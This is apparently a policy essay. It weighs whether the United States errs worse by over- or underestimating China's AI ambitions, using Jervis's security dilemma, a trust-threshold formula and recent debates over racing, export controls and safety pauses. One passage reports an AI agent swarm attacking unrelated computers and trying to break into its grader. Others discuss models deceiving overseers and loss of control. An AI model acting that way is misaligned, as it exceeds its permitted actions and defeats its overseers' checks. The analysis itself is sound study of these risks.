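# Which mistake about China costs the United States more when misaligned AI threatens both

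## Two models of a rival and the cost of misreading it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and neither government knows for sure what the other wants from it. International relations theorists call what a state fundamentally wants its *type*, which rivals have to infer. A *security seeker* wants to keep what it has, and expands or arms only because it feels unsafe. A *greedy state* wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. Any American policy on AI depends on a guess about which type China is. Mistaking a security seeker for a greedy state is a *false alarm*, and the reverse mistake is a *miss*.

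A government worried mainly about a miss has reason to *race*, meaning to develop the most capable AI as fast as possible to have it before its rival does. A government worried mainly about a false alarm has reason to prefer *restraint*, meaning to limit the pace or scale of AI development, alone or by agreement. Arms races ordinarily pose this problem, but AI adds *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a misaligned system became powerful enough, people might no longer be able to correct or stop it. This *loss of control* would harm both countries, whichever of them had built the system.

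Most of the tools for thinking about the two mistakes come from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis (1976) described how one state's attempts to make itself secure leave other states feeling insecure. Each state tends to assume the worst of the others and respond accordingly, and the images leaders form of their own and their rivals' aims become hard to change.

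### The security dilemma

States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) illustrates the consequence with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who doubts his companions will still chase the rabbit. Voicing his doubt makes matters worse because it gives the others reason to doubt him.

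This problem is harder for states, because a government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors to stay content, and because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis calls this second difficulty the security dilemma. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the fleet Britain needed to guard its shipping lanes before the First World War could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the Germans had noticed that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

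People inside a government find it hard to see that a rival may fear their defensive measures. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson maintained that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear it. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggressiveness. Jervis treats the exchange as a failure of empathy, in which a government assumes its rival can see its good intentions and so takes every protest as a sign of hostile intent.

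He also reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author considered three cases, in which Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build, and concluded that building was, on balance, to Britain's advantage. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built a railway. An argument about AI that compares only winning a race with losing it similarly omits the case in which neither country races.

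Spirals can happen without misperception. In *Three Types of Spirals*, an MIT teaching note, Van Evera describes states that know their measures threaten the other side and expect a hostile reply, but go ahead because they see no other way to be safe. He calls this a tragedy. He reserves the word "blunder" for spirals that start from a false belief, such as that threatened states usually give in or that the other side has no interests at stake. Better knowledge of China could prevent a blunder, but it would help much less with a tragedy, in which both governments understand each other and still cannot find a safe way to stop.

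### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book contains two models of how a state that wants peace can bring on a war by choosing the wrong instrument.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival because it believes firmness will improve the rival's behaviour. But the rival is a security seeker, so the pressure frightens it, and it arms or hardens its demands. The first state concludes that it was too gentle and applies more pressure. In this way, two countries with minor differences can end up close to war.

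In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, and the state makes concessions believing they will satisfy it. The aggressor concludes that threats work and makes more of them. If the state later decides to stand firm, the aggressor may not believe it and may push past what the state will tolerate. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, another MIT teaching note, points out that this sequence requires the state to misjudge the effect of its concessions and the aggressor to misjudge the warnings that follow.

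The two world wars are the standard examples. On the usual spiral reading of 1914, the European powers had differences they could have bridged, but they exaggerated one another's hostility, and each relied on threats that confirmed the others' fears. In the 1930s the British made the opposite mistake, partly because of what they believed had caused the earlier war. They thought Hitler had limited, legitimate grievances and tried to address them. Jervis writes in the 1978 article that this policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only the status quo, and that it helped destroy Europe.

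Neither case fits its model very well, as Jervis (1988) acknowledges in *War and Misperception*. Hitler and his opponents both preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required, so reading him correctly would not have prevented the war but would have brought it forward to a time when Britain and France could have won fairly quickly. The harm done by misreading him is therefore better measured by comparing the war they fought with that easier war than with peace.

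British officials disagreed about Germany's aims before 1914. Eyre Crowe set out his view in a memorandum, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Jervis writes that nobody can yet be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. If historians with access to the archives cannot determine what Germany wanted, American officials should not count on determining what China wants before they have to act.

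Worsening hostility does not show which model applies either. Relations between the United States and Japan deteriorated throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis argues that the exchange of threats in this apparent spiral largely revealed an existing conflict of aims, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept it. A series of export controls and retaliation between Washington and Beijing would fit either model.

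Jervis concludes that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about the rival's intentions. People who think a rival is seeking security tend to favor conciliation, and people who think it is greedy tend to favor firmness. According to the teaching note on the two models, concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, because a strong state is more likely to believe its threats produced them. They are also riskier when what is conceded is cumulative, meaning that having it helps the rival take more. A lead in AI could well be cumulative. The division into two types is a simplification, since a state can be both greedy and insecure, as the political scientist Charles Glaser has argued.

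### What each mistake costs

Jervis writes in the 1988 article that either error can lead to war, and that a state that cannot resolve its uncertainty about a rival should look for policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. It should combine firmness and a visible willingness to fight with reassurance and a real readiness to consider the other side's interests. He refers readers to the 1976 chapter for more, but concedes that neither officials nor academics have fully worked out how to do this. Where no such policy is available, a government has to choose which error to risk, so it needs some idea of how much harm each would do.

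The popular view that false alarms do little harm ignores how the rival will react. Jervis describes this as a common bias among leaders with peaceful intentions, who expect everyone else to recognise them as peaceful. He quotes Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, explaining the thinking of Senator Henry Jackson, for whom Perle then worked. Perle said, roughly, that if Soviet intentions are in doubt, the United States should build up its arms. If the Soviets are aggressive, the country will need the weapons, and if they are not, it has only wasted some money.

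In the 1978 article, he weighs the losses differently. Spending on weapons is a small part of the harm from reacting quickly and severely. Most of it comes from losing the gains of cooperation and raising the danger of needless arms races and wars. The greater that harm, the longer a state should wait for fairly unambiguous evidence before it treats a rival as one that only force can check.

The more vulnerable a state is, the more it suffers if it fails to recognise an aggressor. Jervis thinks the strongest force behind the security dilemma is the fear of exploitation, which means cooperating while the other side does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was surrounded by sea and could still stop an aggressor whose aims had become clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already have been in grave danger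 by that point, so it had to react to much weaker signs.

The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about the same point. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb, because their dispute was over how dangerous it would be to come second. Much of the present argument about AI is also over that danger.

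A state that can survive being cheated also gains time, because it can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to move at the same moment. Inspection helps for a similar reason, and so does breaking one large bargain into many small ones, since each betrayal then does little damage and shows up early.

Jervis argues that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over offence, and when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. Both conditions depend on geography and technology, and together they produce four possible worlds. In the worst, attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell a defensive force from an offensive one, so a security seeker has to arm in a way that looks like preparation for conquest. In the best, a security seeker can protect itself with forces that threaten no one, and a rival that builds offensive forces reveals its aims.

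Advanced AI does badly on the second condition. The same general-purpose system can find a software flaw for a defender to repair or an attacker to exploit, so a state that watches a rival build one learns little about what it is for. It is an open question whether AI favours attack or defence overall, and the answer may differ between uses.

### The trust threshold

Jervis writes in the 1978 article that a state deciding whether to cooperate or defect has to go beyond the payoffs and calculate the expected value of each choice, which means estimating the probability that the other side will cooperate.

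Let *p* be the probability, in the state's own judgement, that the rival is a security seeker. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each measured against what the state would have got from the right policy toward that type of rival. Racing is a mistake only if the rival is a security seeker, so its expected cost is *pF*. Restraint is a mistake only if the rival is greedy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*M*. Restraint is the better policy when

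(1 − *p*)*M* < *pF*, or equivalently *p* > *M*/(*M* + *F*).

The *trust threshold*, *M*/(*M* + *F*), is the lowest probability that the rival is a security seeker at which restraint is the better policy. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.9. In Perle's argument, a false alarm wastes money and a miss leads to defeat, so the threshold is close to 1. If a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss, the threshold falls to 0.25, and restraint can be the better policy even toward a rival that is probably greedy.

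Suppose a prize is worth 1 to the United States. The prize might be a future in which China cannot dominate the United States through superior AI. If the United States shows restraint, it keeps the prize if China is a security seeker and loses it if China is greedy. If the United States races, it has a 30% chance of losing the prize whichever type China is, so racing is worth 0.7 in both cases.

| American policy | China is a security seeker | China is a greedy state |
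|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 1 | 0 |
| Race | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The loss from a false alarm is *F* = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the loss from a miss is *M* = 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The threshold is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70. A government that is 60% confident that China is a security seeker should race, and one that is 80% confident should hold back. The threshold is sensitive to the odds of the race. It would be 0.90 if racing left only a 10% chance of losing the prize, and 0.50 if it left a 50% chance.

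These numbers are illustrative and rest on crude assumptions. A greedy China might not take everything from a United States that held back, and racing against a security seeker might go better or worse than racing against a greedy state. The example does show that two analysts can disagree about policy because they differ over China's type (*p*) or over one of the costs (*M* or *F*), even when they agree on the rest.

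The rule also yields the list of things that, according to Jervis, make cooperation more likely. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the state's own move first. Suppose a security-seeking rival cooperates and a greedy rival defects. The loss from a false alarm is then the difference between mutual cooperation and exploiting a cooperative rival, so *F* = CC − DC. The loss from a miss is the difference between mutual defection and being the only one to cooperate, so *M* = DD − CD. *F* rises when mutual cooperation brings larger gains or exploitation brings smaller ones. *M* falls when cooperating alone does less harm or mutual defection does more. All four changes lower the threshold. The remaining item on his list, a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate, is a rise in *p*.

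If a state would gain more by pulling ahead of a restrained rival than by sharing restraint with it, *F* is negative and no amount of confidence justifies holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, at least if the game is played only once. An American who thinks the country would be better off as the sole owner of the most advanced AI than under any arrangement with a peaceful China believes, in effect, that the United States is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

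Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on the same structure in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as a state's belief that the other side prefers to return cooperation rather than exploit it. Trust plays no role in a Prisoner's Dilemma, he argues, because any cooperation there rests on fear of punishment. In his own models, players do not know whether they face a security seeker or an expansionist. A security seeker cooperates only if its trust reaches a minimum level, which depends on the payoffs. Trust here is the *p* of the rule, and the minimum level corresponds to *M*/(*M* + *F*).

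In Kydd's version, unlike the one-sided rule, China has a threshold too, because cooperation needs enough trust on both sides. A security-seeking China would still race if it took the United States for a greedy state. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is a security seeker at 80%, and the chance that such a China would trust the United States enough to hold back at 75%. The probability that China reciprocates American restraint is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. This is below the example's threshold of 0.70, even though the 80% chance that China is a security seeker is above it. American conduct affects the 75% figure, so Washington has a reason to care how its AI programme looks from Beijing.

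Jervis judged in 1988 that when states estimate *p*, they overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. They think their own positions are more reasonable than they are, they see threatening motives in acts that a disinterested observer would call partly cooperative, and they notice crises and new weapons more than quiet concessions. In 1950 Acheson saw no danger that China would enter the Korean War in self-defence, because he thought the Chinese must know that the United States did not threaten them. When China did enter, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. Jervis counts the British view of Germany in the 1930s as one of the rare exceptions.

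Kydd's results are somewhat in tension with this. He finds that when players reason correctly, a spiral can trap two security seekers, but spirals that involve a real expansionist are far more likely, and he interprets the start of the Cold War that way. The two findings are compatible because Kydd assumes rational players, while Jervis describes how leaders fall short of rationality. Together they suggest that an American estimate of *p* may well be too low, though a spiral in progress is still some evidence that the rival is greedy. Neither Kydd nor Jervis estimates the size of the correction. Kydd does show how a state can change its rival's estimate through costly signals, which are acts that a greedy state would be less willing to take than a security seeker.

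### A danger common to both sides

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is fast if it takes months or less. Researchers disagree about how quickly takeoff would go and how likely a superintelligent system is to be misaligned. If such a system were misaligned, its developers might have no second chance to correct it, and a fast takeoff would leave them little time to notice the problem.

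Jervis's models leave out this danger. In each of his four outcomes, the payoffs depend on what two states choose to do, and a state has to fear a rival's weapons only because the rival might use them. A battleship can sink or be captured, but it does not acquire aims of its own. His approach was reasonable for the problems he was studying, and it explains why Perle could think of surplus weapons as harmless to their owner.

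Jervis comes closest to this in the 1978 article when he points out that war sets off events no one can predict or control. He notes that if both states rank mutual defection as the worst outcome, the game changes from a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to stand firm does better to give way. In 1988 he applied the idea to nuclear war, arguing that either superpower could avoid catastrophe by backing down at the last minute, as long as it kept its freedom of action.

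If superintelligence is misaligned, neither giving way nor winning the race protects a country. If the United States gives way and China builds a misaligned superintelligence alone, both suffer the loss of control, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The values in the worked example, 0.7 for racing and 1 for restraint toward a security seeker, are therefore correct only if whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it.

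## The case that underestimating China's ambition costs more

Someone can fear a miss more than a false alarm without believing that China is probably greedy. If a miss would do many times as much harm, the trust threshold is high, and even a modest chance of a greedy China justifies racing. The argument that a miss would do so much harm has four premises: the first state to build superintelligence may gain lasting dominance; a greedy Chinese government would use that dominance to coerce other countries; American restraint would give China the lead; and the United States could not reverse the loss afterwards.

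### From a lead in AI to lasting defeat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case early in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. A state a year or two ahead at that point might gain a military edge like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thought this edge might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, for instance if better sensors could locate hidden submarines.

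Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was more tentative. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Both men were describing a large *winner's advantage*, the power that the first state to build superintelligence gains over the other.

The second premise is about what China would do with such power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the firmest case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing that China wants to reorganise the world order and is planning an invasion of Taiwan. They expect China to sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, since American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China favours arms control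 because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. On this view, the probability that China is a security seeker is close to zero, and restraint would be wrong almost regardless of how the harms of the two mistakes compare.

Amodei relies more on China's form of government. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Elsewhere he has described AI-controlled drone swarms and a worldwide dictatorship that can see everything anyone does. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule at home does not show that a government threatens other countries. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious doctrine.

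The objection is right that an autocracy can be a security seeker, but Amodei does not need to prove that China is greedy. If the winner's advantage is large enough, he only needs to show a real chance that some Chinese leader would abuse it, and today's leaders cannot commit their successors to moderation. His case is weaker on the size of the advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He thinks Amodei asserts this step more than he demonstrates it.

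On the third premise, Amodei had argued before his September essay that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is too valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, shared this concern. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead and "every month counts."

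This premise assumes that Chinese progress does not depend much on American progress, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes. Chinese developers save effort by learning from existing American models and methods, partly through *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. The article concludes that limits on American computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, underestimating China's ambition does less harm than the position supposes, at least when the restraint is moderate.

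The last premise is that the loss would be permanent. Supporters think superintelligence would put the United States in the position of Jervis's Austria, which could not safely wait for a rival to reveal its aims. Dodge and Hochberg write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, so a country in second place would have no separate defence to rely on. If takeoff were slow, the gap would open more slowly, and the United States might see the danger in time to respond.

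### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner argued that the risk of misalignment is a reason for the United States to be ahead in AI. If a developer sees signs that its newest system is deceiving its overseers, it needs to stop, find the cause and perhaps retrain the system. It may feel unable to stop if a rival is only two months behind, but a two-year lead would give it time. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to build a lead and then give up part of it during the dangerous period when AI systems were improving themselves.

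The argument holds only if safety research benefits from the extra time, the developer recognises when to slow down, and whoever controls the lead is willing to lose some of it. The effort to get ahead must also add no more danger than the pause later removes. Whether it does depends on how likely misalignment is.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, that it is time to slow down, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded it. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

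He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, though this is his judgement and not a measured effect. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them.

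His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevents such agreements. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

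The same essay calls for holding China back. It asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two demands are compatible if the lead widens because China slows down. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. A longer lead would therefore let them slow down further.

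So Amodei wants American companies to go more slowly and China to go more slowly still. Amodei (2026) keeps both goals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he proposes laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. He also wants the United States to hold safety talks with China while maintaining export controls.

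Other people who fear a Chinese lead reject the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that the winner of the AI race wins everything. If they are right, any slowdown that gives up part of the lead is hard to justify, even one designed to preserve most of it.

### The Trump administration's argument

The administration also wants the United States to lead, but misalignment plays a much smaller part in its reasoning. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan recommends research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, but it focuses mainly on faster innovation, more infrastructure and wider sales of American technology.

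Trump was blunter after Amodei's September essay, describing the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. He also called fear of AI a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In these statements, both men treat the winner's advantage as almost unlimited and leave out the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Like Perle in his argument about the Soviet Union, they assume that a false alarm does little harm.

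Policy has been less one-sided than the rhetoric. After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, the two governments agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but VOA reported that Trump did not want to share the American technological lead. At home, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to take steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed.

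The administration also does not consistently describe China as greedy. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice, neither time with concern about its political aims. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that a decent peace is possible on terms China could accept. A government can want to win a race for economic and military reasons without having decided what its rival wants. In that case, its argument for speed depends on how much it would gain by winning, and evidence that China is a security seeker would do little to change it.

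### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced AI chips are the main policy that follows from this position. Training and running the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and American and allied companies dominate the supply of the best chips and the machines that make them. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these products the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Washington introduced broad controls in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years.

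80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. In a May 2026 policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic argued that the democracies' main task was to avoid squandering this advantage. The paper cited an analysis, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, which projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion in addition to its security argument.

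Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than the hardware gap would suggest. Distillation is part of the reason, and so are gaps in the export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misrepresenting the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which let a customer rent computing power without importing any hardware. Dodge and Hochberg describe both cases and cite estimates that the allied hold over the supply chain could last five to ten years, depending on enforcement. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this material, so the estimates deserve some caution.

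The administration's record on controls is mixed. In May 2025 it withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. By mid-September 2026, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it still restricted the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip still useful for advanced work. Beijing had avoided buying the H200 to build up its own chip industry. Washington had also held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies accused of systematic distillation. The president, who rejects a slowdown, has therefore been more permissive on chips than the executive who asks for one.

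If China is greedy, the controls give the United States more time and limit what China can do with its models, but if China is a security seeker, they are part of the response to a false alarm. The economic costs include lost sales and Chinese retaliation. China supplies components for American data centres and rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Stricter controls could upset the truce that keeps the rare earths flowing. The controls also give Beijing a reason to build an independent chip industry, which would make them less effective over time.

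The political damage may be larger. A security seeker that loses access to a technology its rival calls decisive has good reason to doubt the rival's intentions. China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook, and the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. A greedy government would make the same complaints, so they reveal little about which kind of government China has. But a security-seeking government that believed them would be less willing to cooperate on misalignment, the danger that most needs cooperation. The New Indian Express describes a formal model of a two-player race in which the state that is behind stops sprinting when its fear of catastrophe grows, but not when its chip supply falls.

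Even so, controls can lower the trust threshold, unlike a faster American programme. Suppose, in the worked example, that controls leave China too short of computing power to exploit American restraint fully, so that restraint toward a greedy China is worth 0.4 instead of 0. The loss from a miss falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while the loss from a false alarm stays at 0.3. The threshold therefore drops from 0.70 to 0.50, so the United States can hold back with less trust.

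That result assumes that controls do not improve the American position in a race. If they also raise the value of racing to 0.8, the loss from a miss is 0.4, the loss from a false alarm is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.67, hardly lower than before. Controls could also make a security-seeking China less likely to return restraint, which would lower the probability that Washington compares with the threshold. Whether controls make restraint easier therefore depends on how the United States uses the advantage and how China interprets it.

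### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The safety argument for building a lead depends on the leading country eventually using it to slow down. But the fear that justifies building the lead is also a reason to keep it. An official who believes that second place means permanent defeat will see no time to spare for safety work. That official will want strong evidence of misalignment before giving up any of the lead, and the evidence may stay ambiguous until late.

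The leading American company may also have a much shorter lead than the country does. If China is six months behind the United States but another American company is six weeks behind, the leading developer has at most six weeks to spare. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of building superintelligence, which would remove much of this domestic competition. Amodei relies on agreement among companies, but some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support. Until one of these arrangements exists, a longer lead over China may do little for safety.

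Commercial incentives add to the doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that trying to lead for the sake of safety also drives others to race. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead accelerates the field.

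He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. These steps are some evidence, but they sacrifice much less than a long delay to a leading model while a rival catches up. Laws that required such a delay under conditions set in advance would be better evidence that the lead would be used for safety. Without them, the safety benefit of a lead depends on later decisions, while the added speed and rivalry begin at once.

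### A rival that expects permanent defeat

The first and last premises also apply to China. If superintelligence brings lasting dominance, a Chinese government that sees itself losing faces the same permanent loss that Americans fear. Even a security seeker might then prefer to sabotage American data centres, or start a war, while it still could. Anyone who argues, as Amodei does, for a lead "as large as possible" needs to answer Bauschard's question about how China would react if the United States gained such an overwhelming advantage.

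Japan's attack on the United States after the 1941 oil embargo is a warning about restricting China's access to chips. The parallel is imperfect, because chips differ from oil and a nuclear-armed China would have far more to lose from a war. But the attack shows that denying a rival an essential resource can make it act sooner, and that a state may fight a stronger opponent if it expects to be even weaker later.

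Aschenbrenner anticipated the problem and suggested that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous systems. This offer might satisfy a China that sought security and trusted the offer. But a China about to fall permanently behind would have to rely on an American promise that it could no longer enforce and that a later president could break. An offer made while China still had some bargaining power would be more credible, but it would give up more of the American advantage.

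China may not see its position as desperate for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He was explaining why talks on cooperation are difficult, but the same belief also gives Beijing less reason to attack. A policy that made the American lead overwhelming would end that belief.

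## The case that overestimating China's ambition costs more

People who fear overestimating China's ambition more than underestimating it base their case on the risk that China would fight if it expected permanent defeat. They can grant that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others and still conclude that the United States should hold back. They think a race would do so much harm, even to the winner, that starting one by mistake is the worse error.

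### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) borrows two assumptions from supporters of racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper does not defend these assumptions but works out what else would follow if both were true.

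The advantage would have to come suddenly, because if AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep pace or intervene before the leader was too far ahead. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a losing state that could still destroy American cities could not be forced to submit.

A nuclear-armed China that understood this might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, betting that the United States would not answer a limited attack with all-out war. Stealing the research would be a less dangerous way for China to keep up, but the better the United States protected its work from spies, the more China would have to rely on force.

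Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to race without this danger, and reject them all. If China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, there would be no Chinese project to beat. If the United States tried to hide its work, a project of that size would still show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If China believed it could win, as McGuire thinks it does now, the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.

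Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would start a war over a rival's computers. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be an extraordinary gamble. They think the danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also describe ways a war could start even if neither government believed in superintelligence. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two governments may each overestimate their own strength. Military AI also leaves them less time to think in a crisis.

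Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a large advantage for the winner makes loss of control both worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of its owner. And if the advantage arrives suddenly, capabilities must be rising very fast, so developers would have little time to find control methods that still work on the newest systems. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance of failure, so their argument shows that a large advantage raises the risk but not that the risk is high. An official who expects control to be easy could accept this argument and still want to race.

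Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that better models help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every intellectual field.) But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a failed test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

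The last danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that if the United States won the race, the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), raises the question of how courts could enforce a ruling against an agency with that much power. Racing makes the problem worse because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. Rendall and colleagues raise the same objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, since an American monopoly could put a dictator in power at home. This risk makes an American victory worth less than people who want to race for democracy's sake suppose, though not as bad as a Chinese one.

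### A trust dilemma

If the dangers are this great, each state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The published table lists the payoffs in an unusual order, but this is the reading that fits their text.)

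With these numbers, a state loses 10 − 2 = 8 from a false alarm and 1 − 0 = 1 from a miss. The trust threshold is therefore 1/9, or about 0.11, so a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less certain each has to be that the other is complying, and the more they can tolerate imperfect verification (checks that a state is keeping an agreement).

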